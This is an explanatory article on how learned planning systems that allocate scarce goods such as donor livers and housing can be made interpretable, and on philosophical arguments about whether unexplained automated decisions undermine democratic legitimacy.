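# Interpretability of learned planning systems and democratic oversight of automated decisions

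## What learned planning systems are, and who must oversee them

A learned planning system is software that chooses actions or allocations to maximise some quantity, and that has learned at least part of how to do this from data or simulation. Such systems suit the allocation of scarce goods, such as donor organs, subsidised flats and places on training courses. One example is the United Kingdom's National Liver Offering Scheme, which has matched livers from deceased donors to patients since 2018. When the National Health Service (NHS) reviewed the scheme, the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, helped to collect patients' views through a guide and survey, *Your voice matters* (2025).

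When a doctor or a housing officer makes a choice like this, other people can ask for the reasons. When software computes the choice, it is less clear whether the public, the people affected and regulators must understand the software to oversee it. The answer depends largely on which part of the system is in question and what each group is trying to do.

### The parts of a planning system

A planning system has four parts. The objective is the quantity the system maximises. The constraints are limits no plan may break, such as the number of flats or a condition that certain flats go only to veterans. The predictions are estimates of what would follow from each possible action. The fourth part is either a decision rule, which maps each situation to an action, or a search procedure, which compares candidate plans and returns the best one it finds.

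In the liver scheme, the objective is extra life. The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the NHS considered: giving livers to the sickest patients (need), to those who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra days of life (benefit). The NHS chose benefit. The predictions come from a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. According to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, the formula uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to estimate survival with and without the transplant, then subtracts the second estimate from the first. The decision rule is to offer the liver to whoever on the national list has the highest score for it. Separate lists for children and for people whose liver has suddenly failed act as constraints.

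People wrote the objective, the constraints and the decision rule of this scheme, and only the predictions rest on data about past patients. Operations researchers call this "predict-then-optimise", and *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) describes the same two layers, a trained model followed by an optimisation step. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, warns that prediction error differs from decision error. Some developers therefore train the prediction model directly on the quality of the final decisions, so its forecasts may not be the most accurate available.

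A planning system can also learn a decision rule that nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning, a program interacts with an environment, receives a numerical reward, and works out from experience which strategies earn the most reward, as the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) explains. Constraints are harder to leave to learning because standard reinforcement learning has no natural way to enforce them, as Büyüktahtakın points out. Even the objective can come partly from data. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier algorithm that queries policymakers to learn how they would trade efficiency against fairness in allocating housing.

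### Hand-coded, readable and opaque systems

How much of this a person can see depends on the software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what they allow officials, citizens and auditors to do.

Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Florida, Texas and California have used them to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and when they failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule wrongly. "Glass-box" systems learn their rules from data, but an expert can still read what they learned. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses a logistic regression (a weighted sum of factors, converted into a probability), so an auditor can look up the weight on each factor. In "black-box"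 systems, even experts cannot usefully inspect the learned logic. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a recruitment model that Amazon trained on ten years of CVs. It marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges or women's sports, though no single line of the model contained this bias. The typology also includes general-purpose models and agents, which are both special kinds of black box.

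These types are not sharply separated. Thousands of overlapping hand-written rules can be too complex for anyone to understand, and so can a regression with thousands of variables. A planning system may also combine several types, for instance a neural network that supplies predictions to a very simple rule, so it is safer to label the parts than the whole system.

### Two flats and four applicants

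A small example shows how the parts work together. A housing office has two identical flats and four applicants. For each applicant a model predicts the gain from housing, meaning how much a flat would raise that person's chance of still having a home a year later. The predictions are 0.42 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.38 for C and 0.20 for D. The planner maximises the total gain:

$$\max\; 0.42x_A + 0.40x_B + 0.38x_C + 0.20x_D \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D \le 2$$

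where each *x* is 1 if that person gets a flat and 0 otherwise. There are six ways to fill both flats. A and B together give 0.82, A and C give 0.80, B and C give 0.78, and every pair that includes D does worse. A and B get the flats.

C was refused a flat as much because of B's number as because of C's own. If the model had given B 0.37, C would have a flat, even with nothing about C changed. A constraint could have the same effect. If A and B both needed a step-free flat and only one of the two flats were step-free, the best plan would be to house A and C. The first difference between planning and scoring one person is therefore that a person's outcome in a plan can depend on the other applicants. A family's Allegheny score depends on that family's records, not on those of other families.

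The example also illustrates the warning about prediction error. If D's true gain is 0.37 and the model has underestimated it by 0.17, the allocation doesn't change, because D would still come fourth even with the correct figure. But if C's true gain is 0.41, an error of only 0.03 in the model's estimate gives the flat to the wrong person.

A planner that looks ahead also scores each action by adding its immediate gain to the expected value of the best choices that will remain afterwards, a recursion called the Bellman equation. Suppose there is an even chance that a fifth applicant, E, with a predicted gain of 0.60, will turn up next month, and that waiting a month would cut B's gain to 0.35. Giving B the second flat today is worth 0.40. Keeping it empty is worth half of 0.60 plus half of 0.35, or 0.475. On these numbers, the better plan is to house A, hold the other flat, and turn B away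 today for someone who may never apply. If E never comes, the choice will look foolish even though it was the best one given the information available, so anyone reviewing a plan has to judge it by what was known when the system made it.

Real systems differ in how much of their decision-making people can see. As a case study, Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers a planner that maximises the expected number of people who leave homelessness. It places each person, on arrival, in one of three queues: services only, short-term rental help, or permanent supportive housing. Each queue is first come, first served, so applicants can learn their place in line and perhaps an estimated wait. They would still need an explanation of why the system put them in that queue.

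Finally, people adapt to a rule once they know it. New York City matches pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers, and officials do not disclose the process to families. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, report that officials defend the secrecy partly by arguing that parents would game the system. Staff in Los Angeles withhold some information about housing for a similar reason. Cofone and Strandburg think the worry is often overblown, because disclosure invites serious gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, people can change those stand-ins, changing them takes little effort or money, and the change makes people look more deserving without making them so.

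If the flat planner gave weight to recorded nights in a shelter, an applicant could meet all four by sleeping there more often than necessary, but applicants can't change their age. Gaming does extra harm in a planning system because whoever moves up the list pushes a particular person off it. Some adaptation is welcome, though. For example, an applicant who learns the rule might notice an error in their file and correct it.

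### What can be opaque, and why

Writers on the subject use its main terms loosely. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Mittelstadt's practical test, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, is whether a well-informed person could consistently predict what the system will do. An explanation is an account a person can follow of why the system produced an output. It may be global, covering how the whole model works, or local, covering one output. For Mittelstadt, transparency concerns how people and institutions designed, tested and govern the system, while the Royal Society uses the word to mean access to the data or the algorithm. Both senses concern what outsiders can see, and they may see a great deal without understanding it.

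Four things in a planning system can be opaque, and each can be opaque without the others. One is the objective. An office may announce that flats go where they are needed most, but "need" could mean several things. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) describes a large US county that assigns people to housing queues by their predicted risk of homelessness, whereas the Los Angeles planner counts expected exits from homelessness. If D faces the highest risk of the four applicants, a planner that ranked people by risk would house D first, and the benefit planner houses D last. The word "benefit" can also leave out important details. The liver score covers only five years, and PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, objects that this limit understates the benefit to younger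 people, who may have decades to gain.

Everyone in the housing office may agree on the objective without knowing why the learned prediction for B is 0.40. The decision rule in the example is simply to rank the four numbers and take the top two, but decision rules can be opaque too. With 200 applicants and 20 flats, there are more than 10²⁷ possible allocations. Once the flats differ and fairness limits apply, simple ranking no longer works, and the search procedure may return a plan with no short explanation of how the inputs led to it. A single decision can also be hard to understand for the person it affects. C may know the objective, the rule and C's own score, and still not know why the application was refused, because the missing fact is in B's file.

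In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in automated systems: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of learned models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) builds on her analysis and gives COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as a clear case of secrecy. COMPAS is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if its developer did not treat the workings as a trade secret, so an order to disclose them would remove most of the opacity.

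Disclosure does little for readers who lack the training to understand what is disclosed. They need an expert adviser or a plainer account. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), even people competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to examine. Researchers have developed methods to address this kind of opacity by explaining a system's outputs after the fact.

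The three sources can be hard to tell apart from outside, and an agency that doesn't want to answer questions has a motive to claim that its system is too complex to explain. Cofone and Strandburg note that the decision-maker chooses the algorithm and therefore its complexity. They add that the decision-maker can still disclose plenty about even the most inscrutable model, including its objective and training data.

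### Who oversees, and what each must be able to do

A person affected by a decision must be able to contest it. To do this, C needs to find out whether the inputs were right, what would have changed the result, and where to complain. Planning makes this difficult because a full answer to C includes facts about B, which B may reasonably want kept private.

The official who handles cases has to review recommendations and sometimes overrule them. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, use the example of an employment service. An algorithm predicts a job seeker's chances of work and recommends, say, a funded course, and an official makes the final choice. The official may know things that are missing from the data, but may also bring in their own prejudices. If officials can overrule the system without limit, the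 people who set its goals no longer control which goals it serves. A good reviewer therefore needs to know the system's objective. In a planning system, the reviewer also needs to know who loses when someone else gains, because giving one applicant a flat out of sympathy means taking it from another.

Regulators and courts audit whether the system obeys the law across many cases, and they need the power to act on what they find. Rost takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: a competent body can observe the conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose consequences. The first condition depends on records. Mittelstadt calls this traceability, and without it nobody can reconstruct a decision later. A planner's records have to include everyone it considered that day, since C's file alone is not enough to explain why the planner refused C. Auditors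 can also receive in confidence the details that applicants might exploit, which removes part of the case for secrecy.

The legislature and the public have a different job, which is to revise the goals. They need to know what the system maximises, what else it could maximise, and who would gain or lose from the change. The liver review put such questions to patients. The British Liver Trust set out the arguments for and against need, utility and benefit, and said almost nothing about the underlying statistics. Senior staff at NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, had the final decision. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* has since reported that the review committee has finished and that the work is moving into implementation.

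## The argument that unexplained decisions are illegitimate

Some philosophers hold that a government has no right to impose decisions on people who can't understand the reasons for them, even when the decisions are good. If they are right, democratic oversight requires interpretability. A housing office that couldn't explain its planning system's decisions would then have a strong reason not to use the system, however many people it helped.

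The argument depends on legitimacy, the property a public procedure must have for a government to rightfully enforce its results. Legitimacy differs from popularity, since people may accept a procedure that wrongs them. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on what political philosophers have written about it.

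Some philosophers judge legitimacy only by results. Others look at the procedure, for example whether the people it affects can follow it and contribute to it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that both matter. Someone who cared only about results could defend cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, and someone who cared only about procedure could defend a respectful hearing that clearly led to a bad decision.

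### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher adapts the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts, or "epistocracy". If some political outcomes are better than others, some people are better than the rest at recognising them, and good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, then it seems to follow that those people should hold most of the power. Estlund rejects this conclusion because, as Danaher reports it, officials must be able to justify a procedure to the people under it with reasons those people can find out and understand. Experts may be unable to put their reasons into words, or into words that others can follow.

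The objection belongs to the tradition of public reason. Because states coerce everyone, including people who disagree deeply about religion and morality, this tradition holds that those who use the state's power must justify it by reasons that all these people could reasonably accept. In the housing example, C narrowly missed a flat. An official who refused C because scripture favoured A and B would fail the test, since C may not share the faith. An official who told C only that the computer is usually right would also fail, because that statement, even if true, gives C very little to examine or dispute. No justification would persuade every actual citizen. Zeynep Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency* that theorists in this tradition therefore imagine a public that thinks more clearly and has better motives than the real one.

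Danaher claims that software can fail Estlund's test just as experts can:

1. A legitimate decision-making procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. As governments rely more on algorithms, people have less scope to do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher supports the second step by pointing to secrecy, to machine learning, and to the way programmers build each new algorithm on top of others, so that an expert may understand one component but not what the whole does. His example is Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but nobody could find anything or keep track of the stock without the software.

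Danaher calls this a threat because it can creep up on a society. Governments adopt algorithms for their speed and accuracy, and end up relying on systems that are harder and harder to understand. But he thinks this loss of understanding has to be weighed against the benefits. An understaffed tax agency, for instance, could use algorithms to find patterns of evasion that its officials would miss. He doesn't recommend dismantling such systems, though he doubts that anyone has a satisfactory way of keeping both the benefits and the understanding. Kingsmith (2026) extends the worry to generative AI in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, arguing that its layers of opacity break the link between transparency and accountability.

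### What "understanding a decision" means

Bartek Chomanski (2022, *Ethics and Information Technology*) reconstructs the argument as claiming that algorithms are opaque, that opacity prevents understanding and informed participation, and that without these a government's decisions have no legitimacy. He thinks only the last premise is open to revision. In his weaker version, a lack of understanding is a presumptive reason to think a decision *less* legitimate. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, as understanding does, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to justify doing so.

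The premise that algorithms are opaque also looks too broad, since the Allegheny child-welfare model and the liver scheme's decision rule are not opaque. For a planning system, the argument has to be made separately for each part.

A more serious problem with the premise linking opacity to understanding is that "understanding a decision" can mean either knowing how the system reached it (the mechanism) or knowing what makes it appropriate (the justification). Chomanski says the premise seems true by definition. An opaque system does, by definition, keep people from understanding the mechanism, but public reason requires that they understand the justification.

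People can understand the mechanism behind a decision without understanding its justification, or the reverse. A programmer might trace every step of a calculation that favours certain postcodes and find no good reason for it. A patient might see why a liver should go to whoever would gain the most life from it, but be unable to follow the survival statistics. The argument that unexplained decisions are illegitimate therefore succeeds only if people need to know at least something about the mechanism to judge the justification.

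Danaher replies that it would not be enough for citizens to know that a tax algorithm picks out the people most likely to evade tax. He argues that respecting citizens as moral equals means letting them scrutinise the factors the system relies on, though not in extremely fine detail. This seems right. If the tax model flagged people for having foreign surnames, its purpose would still sound reasonable, and only someone who knew about the surnames could see what was wrong. But his reply supports a much weaker demand than full interpretability. People would need to know only enough about the mechanism to test the justification, and Danaher doesn't say exactly how much that is.

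Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects instead that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. This is a problem for anyone who objects to rule by software as such. It matters less for a housing office, because officials chose the planner and the obligations remain theirs. Kate Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar both build on obligations of this kind and say more precisely than Danaher what people need to understand.

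### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

From 2009, schools in Washington, D.C., used a model called IMPACT to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people in this position can no longer engage in "informed self-advocacy". The term covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes or unfair treatment put right. These abilities matter most in institutions where some people hold power over others and nobody can realistically opt out, such as the courts or the welfare system.

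Vredenburgh uses a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to show that this interest supports a right. The interest must be important, widespread and under threat. The proposed protection must serve it better than the alternatives, without imposing an intolerable burden.

Two kinds of explanation pass the test. The first gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need if they want to influence or challenge it. The second gives the rule and what generally brings about the outcomes it rewards, such as what tends to help borrowers repay their loans, which people need if they want to plan. Vredenburgh doesn't require a full history of how the software processed one person's case. An institution may keep its complex model and explain it through a simpler, high-level description.

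Australia's automated system for recovering welfare payments, known as Robodebt, treated annual income as if it were earned evenly through the year, so it sent false debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised a general description of this method, people could correct mistakes without detailed information about their own notices.

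Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of wrongdoing, such as an audit, would be cheaper than an explanation and just as useful. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father with legal training, and they wouldn't know what the score was meant to measure, or how well it did so, unless the employer had to give its reasons.

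A harder objection to answer is that a simple description of a very complex model may be too inaccurate to use. Vredenburgh's response depends on what is at stake. When a decision imposes a serious harm or concerns something people are entitled to, an institution must not use an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to work out how to comply. When a decision distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that competitors are equally able to use it. A planner that allocated housing people had a legal right to would therefore face a stricter standard than one that allocated discretionary places.

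Planning makes one part of this right less useful. C could follow the office's advice, raise the predicted gain from 0.38 to 0.41, and still lose next month to two new applicants with higher scores. An explanation would help C challenge the decision or argue for a different rule, but C couldn't learn from it how to be sure of a flat. Vredenburgh allows for something like this, saying that when there are few routes to a good that people badly need, the better remedy may be to open more of them.

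### Lazar's duty to explain power to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that explanations are owed mainly to the whole political community, because illegitimate power wrongs everyone with a right to decide how power is used. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they cannot do the same in return. Its use is normally permissible only if it serves justified ends, follows proper procedures, and is authorised by the people subject to it. Lazar argues that procedure and authority both depend on publicity, meaning that citizens must be able to find out whether officials have met these standards.

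Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up a piece of litter. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer any authority, because the constable has no way to prove the appointment.

Lazar makes a similar claim about equality. Social relations depend partly on how people understand them, so people who can't tell whether officials are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals. One could object that an office that was fair in secret would still treat people fairly, even if it failed to reassure them. But for most of his purposes, Lazar needs only the weaker claim that people can't hold officials to a standard if they can't check whether the officials have met it.

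He lists many things to check, including the rules the system applies, the data behind it, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who built and authorised it. He also includes robustness, meaning whether a small change in the inputs would have reversed the result. That would matter to C, who lost to B by 0.02. An agency can supply much of this information without making every step of its model intelligible.

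Lazar argues that someone who makes every choice by horoscope, and happens to do well, is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks the same holds for a community that relies on models even specialists can't really understand.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, offer a rival account of what is wrong with opacity. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using an opaque system can violate those duties. On this account, the fault lies in how the office treated C, so it would presumably remain even if C never wanted an explanation.

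### Who has to understand, and at what level

If every citizen had to understand every automated decision, hardly any government would be legitimate, including government by human officials. Chomanski explains that few people would try, often rationally, because learning how an algorithm works takes time and money and one vote is unlikely to change anything. He cites a project that gave residents mapping software to help them take part in city planning but failed to increase participation, probably for this reason.

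But he also thinks it isn't enough that people could understand a system in principle. He imagines a city that must consult the public before changing its laws and holds the meeting somewhere only a helicopter can reach, so everyone may attend but few can afford the trip. An agency that publishes code only specialists can read does something similar, and the people most affected by its decisions are often among those least able to pay for the training needed to read it.

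Lazar's standard falls between these extremes. He argues that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to work out whether officials are using their power properly. Vredenburgh would give people free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

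Danaher doubts that having experts interpret the systems would solve the problem. Neither citizens nor judges could challenge the experts' explanations with much confidence, so rule by algorithm would give way to the rule by experts that Estlund rejected. Danaher accepts that governments already depend on experts, but sees this as a compromise that data-driven systems may make worse. Pamuk adds that the experts who interpret these systems for governments often work for the companies that built them.

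These are good reasons to care whom the experts work for, but they don't count against expert help in general. A housing adviser with no stake in the planner enables C to make arguments C couldn't make before. The supplier's own staff are much less likely to do that.

Scholars also disagree about whether explanations should cover single decisions or whole systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a general right to either. They argue that such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to secure what people want from it. They also see no reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies that rest on social or natural science. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right.

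Rarity seems a weak reason to refuse explanations, because C can't know whether C's case is one of the rare ones before seeing an explanation. It is a better reason to give explanations on request. Lazar asks for little more than this. He wants institutions to be *able* to explain their decisions when called on, and he allows them to explain them at the level of the system.

Pamuk thinks explanations of single decisions can distract people from the most important choices. When the pandemic stopped A-level exams, the British government used an algorithm to set grades from schools' past results, pupils' earlier results and teachers' rankings. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. If one of these students had been told that a higher ranking would have helped, the explanation would not have revealed this pattern.

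Pamuk thinks the government helped people trace the pattern to particular choices, and to those who had made them, by explaining that it aimed to limit grade inflation and keep grades close to past averages. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's top civil servant both resigned. Pamuk argues that the algorithm would have passed Lazar's tests, since it had proper authorisation and broke no law. The case is limited evidence about learned systems, however, because people had written the algorithm's rules and students could see that their grades had dropped.

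Allegheny County, by contrast, published its model's methods and commissioned outside reviews, yet researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased. According to Pamuk, its designers never publicly defended the trade-offs they had made.

Pamuk therefore asks officials for a "system-level justification", which covers what a system is meant to do, how they trained it to do that, and who gains and loses from it. Unlike stricter forms of public reason, this justification doesn't have to satisfy everyone. Officials may appeal to partisan values as long as the public can understand their reasons, dispute those reasons openly, and punish the officials if the reasons are bad.

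### What a housing office would have to explain

If the argument succeeds in this more limited form, the housing office owes the public a reason for maximising the number of people still housed after a year rather than putting those at greatest risk of homelessness first. Officials would have to say who chose this objective and admit that it can leave people like D with nothing. They could do this even if the prediction model were opaque. If the office learned its objective partly from policymakers' answers to questions about fairness, someone with the authority to adopt it would still have to state and defend it.

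The office also has to defend the decision rule and the predictions behind it. If the planner keeps a flat empty in case E applies next month, officials need a reason for making B wait. They also need to show that the predictions are good enough to use in deciding who gets a home. An opaque model causes the most trouble here. A record of accurate forecasts is a reason to trust the model, but Danaher would still want to know which factors it uses. If the office can't identify these factors, it can't rule out that some are improper.

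Finally, C needs reasons for the refusal. Without naming B, the office can give C the facts in C's own file, the rule, the lowest successful score and a way to appeal. It should also be able to show why the plan didn't include C. With four applicants, it only has to show that giving B's flat to C would have cut the total predicted gain from 0.82 to 0.80. With 200 applicants, different kinds of flat and limits on who can have each, it would have to run the planner again with C guaranteed a flat and compare the two plans.

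## The case for decision rules short enough to read

The housing office could avoid much of this work by using a decision rule short enough for C to read. C could check the refusal against the rule, and voters could debate whether the rule was good. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should generally be made this way. She says agencies shouldn't buy an opaque model and add explanations to it, because the explanations can be wrong and a readable model would usually work just as well.

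### Why explanations of opaque models can mislead

An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that matches the original 90% of the time gives about one person in ten a false explanation, and readers can't tell which explanations are false.

An imitation can also match the original model's answers while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race directly.

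This argument applies only to explanations from a second model that imitates the planner. When the housing office reruns its planner with C guaranteed a flat, it uses the planner itself, so there is no second model that could be wrong.

Rudin also raises practical objections to complex models that would hold even if the explanations were perfect. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out, an omission that would be obvious in a three-line rule.

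Such a rule exists. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or if the person has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. It looks like something a police officer might have made up, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list of rules *f* that minimises

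$$\text{share of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin suggests two possible laws. The first would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The second, weaker law would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The second seems easier to enforce, since it makes organisations try the alternatives without requiring a regulator to decide what counts as equal performance. Either law would hurt companies that charge for each prediction, because customers would have little reason to keep paying for a three-line rule that anyone can copy. Rudin proposes paying developers a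 lump sum instead.

### Why an accurate simple rule often exists

Rudin's case depends on simple models being accurate enough. The main argument that they are starts from the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. The models whose accuracy is close to the best form the "Rashomon set". If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

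*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the effect with the Rashomon ratio, the share of all the models under consideration that belong to the set, and proves that, under certain assumptions, simpler accurate models exist. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason the ratio is often large for tables of data about crime, health and lending. It shows that noisier data lead to larger ratios when analysts train models in the usual way. Housing data are probably noisy in this sense, because whether someone still has a home after a year depends partly on illness, landlords and luck that a form doesn't record.

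An agency can roughly estimate the size of the set before it buys anything. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different learning algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included notes on cables dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

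A good simple rule may not exist for a given problem. The argument for simple rules is strongest for records with meaningful columns, such as age or months without a home, and weaker for images. Housing and benefits offices mostly hold records with such columns.

Planning adds a difficulty because two models can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about individuals. If one predicts a gain of 0.40 for B and 0.38 for C, and the other predicts the reverse, the choice of model decides who gets the second flat. Rudin sees the abundance of good models as freeing experts to pick one they can understand, but C could reasonably ask why they picked one that put B first.

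### Learning a tree that allocates housing

Rudin's examples make predictions, but a planner has to choose actions. One readable way to choose them is with a policy tree, or prescriptive tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests ("policy" is the machine-learning word for a decision rule). A person starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each answer, and ends at a point called a leaf, which states what help to give.

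Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*, define the best tree as the solution to

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_d} \; Q(\pi), \qquad Q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\pi(X))\,\big]$$

Here *X* stands for a person's recorded characteristics, π for a tree, and π(*X*) for the help the tree assigns that person. *Y*(*k*) is the outcome the person would have after receiving help of type *k*, for example 1 if they are still housed a year later and 0 if not. 𝔼 means the average over the whole population, so *Q*(π) is the average outcome if an office used the tree for everyone. Π*_d* is the set of trees in which nobody faces more than *d* tests. A tree has at most three tests and four leaves when *d* = 2, and at most seven tests and eight leaves when *d* = 3.

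The hard part is estimating *Q*, because nobody knows what would have happened to a person who got a flat if they had got rental help instead. There are three common methods:

- **Reweighting** uses only the people who happened to receive what the tree would have given them, and counts each one more heavily the less likely they were to receive it. If officials gave flats to one in four people with a certain history, each of those who got a flat counts four times.
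- **The direct method** trains a model to predict the outcome of each type of help, then averages its predictions for the help the tree assigns.
- **The doubly robust method** starts with those predictions and uses reweighting to correct their errors. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right.

All three assume that past decisions depended only on facts in the records. If caseworkers gave flats to people who struck them as likely to cope, without recording that impression, flats would look more effective than they are and the tree would recommend too many of them. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption in practice. Reading the finished tree wouldn't reveal the problem either.

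Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, apply decision trees to youth homelessness in the United States. Many communities there use a survey to score each young person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. The usual advice is to offer permanent supportive housing to those who score 8 or more, short-term rental help to those who score 4 to 7, and only basic services to the rest. Rahmattalabi and colleagues learn new cut-offs by grouping people who benefit to a similar degree. In their illustration, a tree for supportive housing splits the scores after 6 and after 10, and a tree for rental help splits them after 8. This makes four queues: 0–6, 7–8, 9–10 and 11–17. A caseworker can find the right queue by comparing the score with the three cut-offs. An optimisation step determines which types of housing each queue may receive,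 and each unit goes to the eligible person who has waited longest.

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, measure a tree's simplicity by counting its branching points and the features it uses. The four queues are very simple by both counts, since they need only three branching points and one feature. But these counts can make a rule look simpler than it is, because that one feature is a score that sums up a whole survey, which has 34 questions in its adult version.

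In the trees that Vayanos and colleagues use, each leaf gives the probabilities of receiving different kinds of help. A leaf might assign supportive housing to 20% of the people who reach it, rental help to 50% and services to 30%. The percentages are set so that expected demand doesn't exceed supply. Two people with identical answers can then get different help, and the honest explanation is that chance decided between them.

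Trees like these also change what C needs to know, because C's queue or chances depend only on C's own answers. Competition with B still affects how long C waits, and the supply of flats still affects where the designers set the cut-offs, but the office can explain C's place in the system without opening B's file.

### Adding fairness limits and decisions over time

Designers can require a tree to be fair by narrowing the set of trees they search. If *Q_g*(π) is the average outcome for group *g*, they can maximise *Q*(π) subject to

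$$Q_g(\pi) \ge w \quad \text{for every group } g$$

so that no group's average falls below a floor *w*. Alternatively, they can limit the gap between any two groups to some number ε. Rahmattalabi and colleagues also give versions of both limits for the amount of each resource a group receives. They prefer to set limits on outcomes, because groups benefit differently from the same help.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues' fairest rule by race makes Black people with middling scores eligible for supportive housing, along with the highest scorers of every race. The project's advisory board, which included housing providers and people who had been homeless, favoured special provision for historically disadvantaged groups. The researchers also produced a rule that ignores race, with a somewhat worse result for the worst-off racial group. Because both rules fit on a page, the public could see and debate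 the choice between them, whereas officials using an opaque model could make the same choice without anyone noticing.

Some decisions recur, such as whether a patient should stay on a scarce ventilator. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, learn one tree for each period. They model a patient's illness as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of health, the available actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. Their algorithm works backwards from the last period, as in the Bellman equation that led the housing office to hold a flat for E, but in each period it can choose only a rule in the form of a tree.

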